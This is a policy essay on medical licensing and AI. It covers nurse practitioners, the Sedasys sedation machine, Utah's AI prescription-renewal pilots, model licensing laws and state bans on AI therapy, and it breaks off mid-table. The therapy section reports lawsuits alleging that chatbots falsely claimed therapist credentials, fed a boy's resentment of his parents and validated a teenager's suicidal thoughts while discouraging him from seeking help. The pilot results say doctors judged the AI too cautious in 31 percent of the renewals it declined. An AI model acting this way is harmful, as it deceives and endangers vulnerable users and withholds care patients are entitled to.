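The American Medical Association calls these laws "scope creep". According to *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, an article by O'Reilly that the association published, it worked with more than 40 state and specialty societies in 2026 to defeat such bills. It has given $5.7 million in grants for this work since the effort began and has now committed $1 million a year. The annual commitment is roughly a dollar for each practising doctor in the country, and the $5.7 million is less than Uber and Lyft spent on a single vote in Austin. State medical societies also spend their own money, so total spending is higher.

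*The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (McMichael, 2017) examines how political spending relates to state rules on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also treat patients without being doctors. States were more likely to keep their restrictions when doctors' groups spent more, and more likely to loosen them when hospital groups spent more. Spending by nurses' groups had a smaller effect. Interest groups tend to spend where they expect results, so it is hard to know how much the money itself achieved. But the finding suggests that nurses owe part of their success to employers who wanted cheaper staff.

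### Prices, pay and access

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, as one would expect if patients can substitute one for the other. It also found, using insurance claims, that strict rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent. An earlier version with the same title (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2014) also found that limits on prescribing reduced nurse practitioners' hours and were associated with longer hours for doctors.

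Strict rules therefore protected doctors' income at the expense of patients or their insurers. The researchers found no sign that these rules improved quality, but they measured quality by infant mortality and malpractice insurance prices. Few infant deaths depend on who carries out a check-up, so these measures could easily miss a modest decline in care under looser rules.

Evidence on access is mixed. Stange (2013) found that growth in the number of nurse practitioners and physician assistants had little effect on the market for office-based care, though patients' use of care responded a little more in states that gave these providers greater autonomy. Traczynski and Udalova (2018), however, found that people used more care after states loosened the rules on independent practice, with some evidence of better quality, and Alexander and Schnell (2019) found better access and outcomes in mental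 health.

A law can improve health in these studies even if nurse practitioners are somewhat worse than doctors at treating the same patient, because some people would otherwise have received no care. Finding out whether nurse practitioners are worse requires a different comparison.

### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared nurse practitioners with doctors using 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 veterans' emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. Both professions practised there without supervision. The study, since revised and accepted by the American Economic Review, a leading economics journal, is the best evidence that reserving some work for doctors protects patients.

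A simple comparison misleads because departments send healthier patients to nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen avoided this by using staff rotas. Managers set these months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty on a given day had nothing to do with who happened to fall ill. The researchers compared patients who came to the same department at similar times but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners working. Each extra one raised a patient's chance of seeing a nurse practitioner by about 19 percentage points. Dividing the change in average outcomes by this change in probability gives the effect of being treated by one:

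effect of a nurse practitioner = change in outcome per extra nurse practitioner on duty / change in the chance of seeing one

The method is sound if the rota affects patients only by changing who treats them. Several checks support this assumption. The characteristics of patients, and of doctors, barely varied with the number of nurse practitioners on duty. Patients who arrived before the nurse practitioners' shifts began, and saw doctors, did no better or worse on days when nurse practitioners came in later.

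| | Nurse practitioners' patients | Doctors' patients | Estimated effect of a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | +11% (18 minutes) |
| Cost of emergency care | $813 | $978 | +7% ($66) |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | +0.25 points |

Nurse practitioners do better than doctors on all three measures in the raw averages, but worse in the study's estimates. The estimates show one extra preventable hospital stay, meaning one that good earlier care should have avoided, for every 400 patients, an increase of a fifth over the average. The study found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days, which averaged about 1.2 percent of patients. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.34 percentage points to a rise of 0.11, so a rise of nearly a tenth in the death rate remains possible.

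Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often than doctors did. They also prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics, which makes sense for someone less sure of the diagnosis, because it is dangerous to give unneeded opioids or withhold needed antibiotics. Even so, more of their patients came back with infections. The gap in length of stay narrowed by about half when both groups had more experience with the condition, but the gap in preventable hospital stays did not.

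Nurse practitioners earned about half as much as doctors, but using them cost more overall. Chan and Chen estimate that sending them a quarter of all emergency patients would save the veterans' health system money on wages but add $197 million a year in other costs, for a net cost of $129 million. If nurse practitioners treated only the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost would be about a fifth as large.

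The case for giving nurse practitioners the simple patients is complicated, because the extra preventable hospital stays among their patients came mostly from less complex cases. They admitted many more of the most severe cases to hospital, at considerable expense, and those patients later had fewer preventable stays.

Doctors' longer training seems to matter, which supports the case for licensing, but performance varied more within each profession than between the two. Within each profession, the gap in yearly medical spending between providers at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about $900,000, roughly three times the average gap between the professions. When one nurse practitioner was randomly paired with one doctor, the nurse practitioner was more productive up to 38 percent of the time. Pay within each profession had little to do with performance. A medical licence raises the average,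 but patients still face large differences among licensed doctors.

The study also does not test a supervision rule, because nobody in it worked under supervision. Only about 4 percent of nurse practitioners work in emergency care, compared with a third in primary care, where the work is usually simpler. Earlier trials in primary care found no difference between nurse practitioners and doctors, but most were too small to detect one. A larger study by Currie and Zhang (2025), also of the veterans' system, found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors in primary care. But most of them worked under supervision, so either the supervision or the easier patients could explain the better result. The evidence justifies caution about replacing emergency doctors, but it is much less relevant to whether a child's check-up should require a doctor's agreement.

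### A machine for routine sedation

The Sedasys machine gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. It tracked their oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness, and had alarms and safety locks. A nurse or the doctor doing the examination could operate it without an anaesthesiologist or a nurse anaesthetist in the room.

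Outside experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended approving Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine, provided a three-person team was present, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The agency rejected the machine anyway in 2010, and the company appealed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had opposed the device before the panel, supported the rejection. Its objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

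These concerns were reasonable, since too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing. But shortly after the FDA's refusal, the company announced that Canada and Europe had approved the machine, according to *J&J's Ethicon Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review.

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 with tight limits, described in Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013). Hospitals could use it only for light to moderate sedation during the two examinations, in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available, and whoever gave the sedation needed training in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing. In the company's own trial data, Sedasys patients had fewer and milder drops in oxygen than patients given older sedatives,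 and 99 percent of Sedasys patients recovered within 10 minutes.

Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and the company withdrew it in March 2016, according to NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure. Only four facilities took part in the initial launch.

### Why Sedasys failed

The US government summary gives lack of market demand as the root cause, and includes under it the anaesthesiologists' opposition and the machine's limit to a few routine procedures. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributes the failure to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses. The way insurers paid for colonoscopies is a good explanation for the poor sales.

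According to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article for operating-room nurses, Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider billed the insurer separately, while the per-case cost of Sedasys came out of the fixed fee that the facility and the examining doctor received for the procedure. Replacing the provider with Sedasys therefore saved at least $400 per case overall but left the facility $150 to $200 worse off. The machine itself could cost up to $200,000, which would add another $40 per case if spread over, for example, 5,000 procedures.

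Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who met the guidelines. After seeing the cost of the disposable parts and the longer set-up time, the hospital restricted the machine to patients who were hard to sedate in the usual way. Its head of gastroenterology thought other hospitals might adopt the machine if Medicare paid for anaesthesia separately from the procedure. The hospital had already met the FDA's conditions, so its decision to cut back supports the payment explanation more than it supports professional resistance.

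Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency and patient satisfaction. Its head of gastroenterology said Johnson & Johnson had told him that the decision to withdraw the machine was "driven purely by economics". The company was cutting jobs and restructuring its medical device business at the time, so a product with weak sales was an obvious one to drop.

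The machine's limits also reduced demand. Many colonoscopy patients were too ill to qualify, so a hospital still needed anaesthesia staff for them. One nurse anaesthetist told AORN that some facilities were probably afraid of lawsuits. In May 2015 the company began a recall in the FDA's most serious class after finding that unapproved disinfecting methods had damaged the control unit's plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. The company denied that safety played any part in the withdrawal.

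Anaesthesiologists' opposition probably mattered most before the launch. It may have contributed to the three-year delay and to the requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional nearby, which removed some of the labour savings. But the FDA could have reached the same decisions on the safety evidence alone. The former president of the anaesthesiologists' society who had led its review of the device told AORN that he was disappointed by the withdrawal. Payment rules look like the largest single cause of the withdrawal, followed by the narrow approval, though the company did not publish its sales and four facilities are a small sample.

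### Why nurses could outlast their defeats

Supervision requirements delayed nurse practitioners' independence much more than their employment. By 2021, about half the states still had not granted them full practice authority, yet there was about one nurse practitioner for every three doctors. Supervision also allowed doctors to hire them and profit from their work, which must have made some doctors less hostile to them.

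Each new graduate also had a personal reason to support the next bill, because a nurse who has spent years training can't easily use that training in another career. The associations therefore tried again after every veto. Johnson & Johnson could put its money into other products, and it gave up on the sedation machine less than three years after approval. It had been the machine's only sponsor, and once it left, no organized group had a comparable stake in asking the FDA for wider use or Medicare for better payment.

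Hospitals also had a stronger financial reason to support nurse practitioners than to buy Sedasys. Employing nurse practitioners saved them money on wages, at least on paper, and their lobbying helped change state laws. Insurers would have received most of the savings from Sedasys, while hospitals would have had to pay for the machine. A company whose main business is medical AI may be more patient than Johnson & Johnson, but it will still need buyers who can keep some of the money its product saves.

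## AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor

Sedasys needed one federal approval and hospitals willing to buy it. An AI system that examines patients and prescribes for them needs several permissions. Doctors control fewer of these than one might expect from their long fight with nurse practitioners.

### Five permissions

| What the system needs | Who decides | How much doctors control |
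|---|---|---|
| Clearance as a medical device | The FDA | Little, though they advise and lobby |
| Permission to practise | State legislatures and licensing agencies | A lot where a medical board decides, little where it only advises |
| Authority to prescribe | State law, with federal rules on top | Much the same as for practice |
| Payment | Medicare, state programmes and private insurers | Some, because the American Medical Association maintains the billing codes |
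| Someone to bear liability | Courts, malpractice insurers and contracts | Some, if a doctor has to lend a name to each order |

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains why language models fit this system badly. The FDA can test a program that reads one kind of scan on a finite set of scans, but a language model may interpret a blood test, adjust a dose and advise on diabetes in the same conversation, which is more like a practitioner's work than a device's.

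States regulate medical practice and the FDA regulates devices, so a company that calls its AI a practitioner can argue that it needs only the state's permission. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, takes this view. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic therefore depends on the agency's restraint, which could end after a serious injury or a change of leadership.

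Liability is the least settled of the five. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says courts have not decided who pays when such a system makes a mistake, mostly because nobody has brought them a case. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic has bought what it calls the first malpractice policy for an AI.

### The eye test that had permission and few users

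IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, cleared these barriers in April 2018, when the FDA authorized it to screen for diabetic eye disease. A clinic worker photographs the patient's retinas, and the software determines whether the patient should see an eye doctor or be tested again in a year, without a specialist looking at the pictures. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the rest.

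The manufacturer accepted liability for the software's mistakes. The test received its own billing code in 2021, and Medicare began paying a national rate of about $45 in 2022. Doctors had little reason to fight the system because it does not prescribe or treat. Primary care doctors could also use it to offer a test for which they had previously referred patients elsewhere.

Clinics at first made little use of the AI test that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found about 15,000 claims for the test by mid-2023. Around 38 million Americans have diabetes. Even if the database had missed nine claims in ten, clinics would have tested only about one diabetic in 250 over two and a half years. Use has probably grown since, but given these early figures, it is hard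 to blame licensing for slow adoption everywhere. Equipment costs may also matter. If a clinic pays $10,000 for a retinal camera and receives $45 per test, it needs more than 220 tests to recover the price of the camera, without counting software or staff time.

### How Utah let an AI renew prescriptions

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. After a patient proves their identity on a website, the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor who works for the company.

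The pilot began in January 2026 with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list includes birth control but no controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs as a precaution. The AI is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

Utah allowed the pilot through a regulatory waiver, without licensing the AI. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the relevant regulator to waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months and may extend the waiver twice. Utah offers the same kind of sandbox for legal services. The regulator for this pilot was the state's Division of Professional Licensing, so the pilot did not need the consent of the doctors on the medical licensing board.

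The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The protest gained the board some influence but no veto. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the AI office.

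### What the first results show

According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, the original plan was for a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. Doctors would check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they had gone to the pharmacy, and later would check only a monthly selection. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions, and the office must agree, before the AI can renew drugs in that group without prior review. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

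Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and one or the other approved 97 percent of the renewals the AI had recommended. The AI declined the remaining 28 percent of requests, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31 percent of those.

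The 97 percent figure overstates the system's performance. If the first doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor could still approve it, but nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on information the AI had collected, so they could not easily notice a question it should have asked. The state has started an independent review.

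The pilot is also too small to rule out rare harm. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If each renewal carries a probability p of serious harm, the chance of no harm in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A clean record over 250 renewals therefore shows with reasonable confidence only that serious harm occurs less than about once in 83 renewals. A drug that seriously injured one patient in 500 would probably pass, which is a good reason to count each group of drugs separately and keep counting after the first stage.

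The state had no robust evidence of benefits at that point either. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. To demonstrate a benefit, the state would need evidence that the pilot's patients miss fewer doses, but it postponed measuring such outcomes until later stages.

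The pilot was still in its first stage in August, so doctors still had to approve renewals. In the next stage, the company plans to have doctors check 10 percent of cases. If the AI keeps passing 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and doctors check a tenth of the rest, they will still see about 35 percent of all requests. That would greatly reduce the number of requests doctors see, but by much less than the 10 percent figure suggests.

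### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved more pilots, with different tests for moving on:

| Company | What the AI may do | Review at the start | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | A doctor approves every renewal | 250 prescriptions in each drug group, and state approval |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | A doctor approves the first 250 requests | More than 98 percent agreement with doctors |
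| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams | Two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | 95 percent agreement, no serious harm, and state approval |

Legion must reach 99 percent agreement over its next 1,000 requests before doctors switch to reviewing only random samples, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement would fall short of both rivals' targets if all three companies measured agreement the same way.

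Nolla's pilot, announced in October 2026, goes furthest because the AI makes the diagnosis and issues the first prescription. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and needs no office visit. At that price, a company can sell directly to patients and avoid insurers. Direct sales are less likely to work for a service that needs blood tests or scans, which cost far more.

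Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, have pilots for renewals and physical therapy. The hospital groups Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Their participation may matter more in the long run than any single pilot, because hospitals' support helped nurse practitioners win independence in other states. In a set of slides titled *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah asked the medical board's members to help assess about 40 further proposals.

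Every prescription in these pilots still carries a doctor's name and licence number. In the later stages, that doctor approves the rules the AI follows and may never see the patient. Utah still requires the doctor's sign-off but has removed most of the work it involved, so one doctor can sign off on thousands of renewals. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, says he hopes for this and expects doctors to manage thousands more patients than they do now.

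The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also leaves all of patients' legal remedies in place, so they have someone to sue, and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state agencies. But either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which makes it a weak basis for a business that has to persuade investors and pharmacies.

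### A licence for AI providers

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to replace such temporary waivers with a permanent licence. It posted version 2.1 of its model law on 25 September 2026. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions that year, but neither state passed one, according to the physician Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

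The law would license companies to provide care through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a person checking each case. A new company would first receive a two-year provisional licence. To earn a full licence, it would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements.

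A licensing agency can block a newcomer by never deciding on its application, and the deadline addresses this weakness. But it also rewards a company for applying to an agency with too few staff to check its claims. The automatic licence lasts at most 90 days, which limits the damage but does not prevent all of it.

The previous version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), includes several provisions to keep doctors from blocking AI. Only four of the nine advisory board members would be health professionals. Any rule that materially restricted AI providers would need a two-thirds vote, or six members, so the professionals could not pass one even with the public member's support. Officials would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients. No other licensing board could restrict the use of a licensed AI service.

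The model law tries to supply most of the missing permissions at once:

- AI providers could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.
- Private insurers could not refuse to pay for covered care solely because an AI provided it.
- Companies would have to carry malpractice insurance, but the law would cap damages for pain and suffering during the trial period if they had followed the rules.

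A state cannot grant FDA clearance. The law describes AI care as a professional service, separate from the sale of a device, but that description does not bind the FDA. A state also cannot make Medicare pay for AI care, or claim federal Medicaid money for it until federal officials agree.

The text suggests requiring insurance of $1 million for each incident and $3 million in total, as a human specialist might carry, though it tells regulators to consider the number of patients. The $3 million total would provide $750 of cover per visit for a doctor with 4,000 visits a year, but only $3 per visit for an AI service with a million. If one software fault injured many patients at once, the policy could run out after three large claims.

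The human standard is also hard to apply because doctors' performance varies widely, as Chan and Chen found, so the result depends on which doctors a regulator chooses for comparison. An AI somewhat worse than the average doctor would fail the test, even though it could, like nurse practitioners, help people who would otherwise receive no care.

Cicero's *The AI Clinical Services Act* summary argues that AI providers would free doctors for complex cases and help rural areas with few specialists. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, from a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, replies that the law would weaken patient protections and the human relationships that good care depends on. The bill's defeats in Idaho and Iowa may be temporary. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, has posted the text as a draft policy,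 ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, so more states will probably consider it in 2027.

### The American Medical Association's case

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposed the Utah pilot from the start. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as on reaching an answer, and that decisions without a doctor's oversight put patients at risk. Association policy requires AI tools to work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. In March 2026 members submitted a resolution to the American Medical Association (2026) for model laws against AI prescribing and against independent licences for AI "providers".

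In August the AMA published a framework on the physician's role. In it, the AMA accepts that individual tasks will change but insists that people cannot be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A second framework in October left more room for AI. It says clinical authority should be "earned through evidence" and uses "licensure" to mean permission to perform a defined function, which a footnote distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine. The AMA also proposed dividing liability according to who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm.

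By October, the AMA was prepared to discuss which functions an AI might perform, while still refusing it professional status. There is a sound argument for that position. A medical board can question a doctor about a decision and suspend that doctor alone, whereas a company's licence covers software that makes the same kind of decision for everyone. The position also protects members' income, because a licensed AI company would compete with them, while an AI authorized for certain functions would more likely work for them. The association used similar language about physician-led teams against nurse practitioners, so its support is weak evidence that the accountability argument is right, and the argument should be judged on its merits.

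Other doctors' groups have asked for measures short of a ban. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, expressed concern about the Utah pilot and urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would remove a federal obstacle by letting an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe, provided that the FDA had cleared it and the state had chosen to authorize it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

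### Does a doctor's review improve the answer?

Human review makes patients safer only if the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she introduces. Several trials published in 2025 compared doctors with and without AI, and some also tested the AI alone.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult cases from a medical journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 34 percent of cases when they worked alone, 44 percent when they could search the internet and medical references, and 52 percent when they could use Google's model. The model alone reached 59 percent, and clinicians who used it left some of its correct diagnoses off their lists.

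Doctors did better in a trial about treatment. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly gave half of 92 doctors access to the AI model GPT-4. Those doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so having doctors review GPT-4's advice made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

Both trials used written cases, which favour a language model because someone has already examined the patient and selected the facts. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead had actors describe symptoms by text message to either a Google system or a primary care doctor. Specialists rated the AI higher on 30 of 32 measures. But doctors seldom work by text message, and the actors had no lumps to examine and no reason to lie about drinking. However,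 all three trials used models that are now several generations old, so the gap between AI and doctors on written cases has probably widened.

The evidence from real patients is about AI that assists clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who received AI warnings made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software decided which scans needed two radiologists and which needed one. Radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading.

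Doctors could also get worse at checking AI as they use it more. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, but in only 22 percent when they worked without it afterward. The study compared two periods and did not randomize, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a law that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes may gradually make them worse at catching them.

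The Utah figures show what is at stake in a routine task. First reviewers questioned 9 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of these cases. Taking the second doctor's view as correct, review stopped a doubtful renewal in 3 percent of cases and delayed a sound one in 6 percent. If H is the harm from a doubtful renewal and D the harm from a needless delay, review helps patients when

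0.03H > 0.06D

or when a doubtful renewal is more than twice as harmful as a delay. That is surely true of a drug like flecainide. It may not be true of a cheap, safe pill for high blood pressure, since a patient who runs out of it faces a risk as well. The case for review therefore depends on the drug, and blanket rules for or against it will be wrong for some patients.

### Doctors, radiologists and patients already use AI

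In a 2026 AMA survey, 81 percent of doctors said they used AI professionally, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. Much of this use is note-taking, paperwork and looking up evidence. Doctors need no new permission to use AI this way because their licence, like a lawyer's, leaves them free to automate their own work.

Radiology is the usual test of whether AI will replace doctors, and it has more FDA-cleared AI tools than any other specialty. *The algorithm will see you now* (Mousa 2025) found that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, up 48 percent from 2015. This is the opposite of the trend the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read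 scans better.

Licensing is only part of the explanation. Most of the tools detect one or two conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong and discuss it with doctors and patients. Doctors also order more scans as scans become faster and cheaper to read, and caps on training places limit how many people can read them. Sign-off requirements protected radiologists while demand grew. They would protect fewer jobs if software read whole scans reliably and demand stopped growing.

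Patients ask chatbots about their health without anyone's permission. More than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care, according to OpenAI figures cited by CHCANYS (2026), an association of New York health centres. OpenAI put total traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which would mean at least 125 million daily messages about health. Utah's pilots handle very few patients by comparison and are supervised far more closely.

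These conversations may help people less than the models' test scores suggest. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in under 35 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and did not always recognize the right answer. Newer models may ask better questions. A rule that requires a doctor's signature does not protect someone who only wants advice. It applies to prescriptions, tests and referrals, and the chatbot may already have persuaded the patient that they do not need one.

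## State bans on AI therapy

In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so rules about signatures and prescriptions would leave most of the work unprotected. Some states have therefore banned companies from selling AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois and Nevada, which acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which acted in 2026. The count depends on what counts as a ban, and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six states with laws aimed at such products, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

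### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The ban covers unlicensed people as well as software. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

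Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding patterns in anonymized data. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session, and accepting a company's general terms of use does not count. Therapists may let AI draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect emotions or communicate with clients as part of their treatment.

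Illinois's rule against AI communicating with clients applies even if a therapist checks every message. It therefore protects more of therapists' work than a sign-off requirement would. In Utah's prescription pilots, one doctor may eventually be responsible for thousands of renewals, whereas an hour of therapy in Illinois still takes an hour of a therapist's time. The rule also prevents therapists from giving clients a chatbot to practise with between sessions.

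The Act's limits on how licensed professionals use AI do not apply to psychiatrists, because its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations of the Act and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum for a company that held a thousand illegal conversations could be $10,000 or $10 million. The Act also gives users no right to sue, so its effect depends on how actively the department enforces it.

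### Who wanted the laws

Barbara Hernandez, an Illinois legislator who championed the Act, compared AI therapy to having stomach pain diagnosed by "some chatbot imitating a real doctor" (Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025)). The professions' part in the campaign is more visible in California, where the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists co-sponsored a similar bill, Senate Bill 903, with an association of behavioural health providers and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The state board that licenses many therapists took the position "support if amended" (California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026)).

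Supporters were open about wanting to protect jobs. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said it would protect consumers and also keep AI from replacing licensed professionals. The union had recently complained to regulators that the health company Kaiser Permanente was using an algorithm to decide how urgently patients needed mental health care.

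Therapists probably lose few clients to chatbots now, because providers are scarce. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. For a therapist with a full schedule, employers automating part of the work are a more immediate threat, which may explain why the bill also restricted AI in clinics.

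The case for protecting users rests largely on lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) describes several. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters. His mother alleges that one character falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of an autistic boy in Texas allege that a fictional psychologist on the same site encouraged his resentment of them. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

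These are allegations, and a death after heavy use does not by itself prove that the chatbot caused it. But they describe dangerous behaviour in enough detail that legislators had good reason to act without waiting for statistics. A ban on selling therapy may not cover the products involved in the worst known cases, however, because Character.AI was sold as entertainment and ChatGPT as a general assistant.

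### California's bill and its veto

The final text of SB 903, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), was looser than the Illinois Act in several ways:

| | Illinois Act | California's SB 903 |
|---|---|---|
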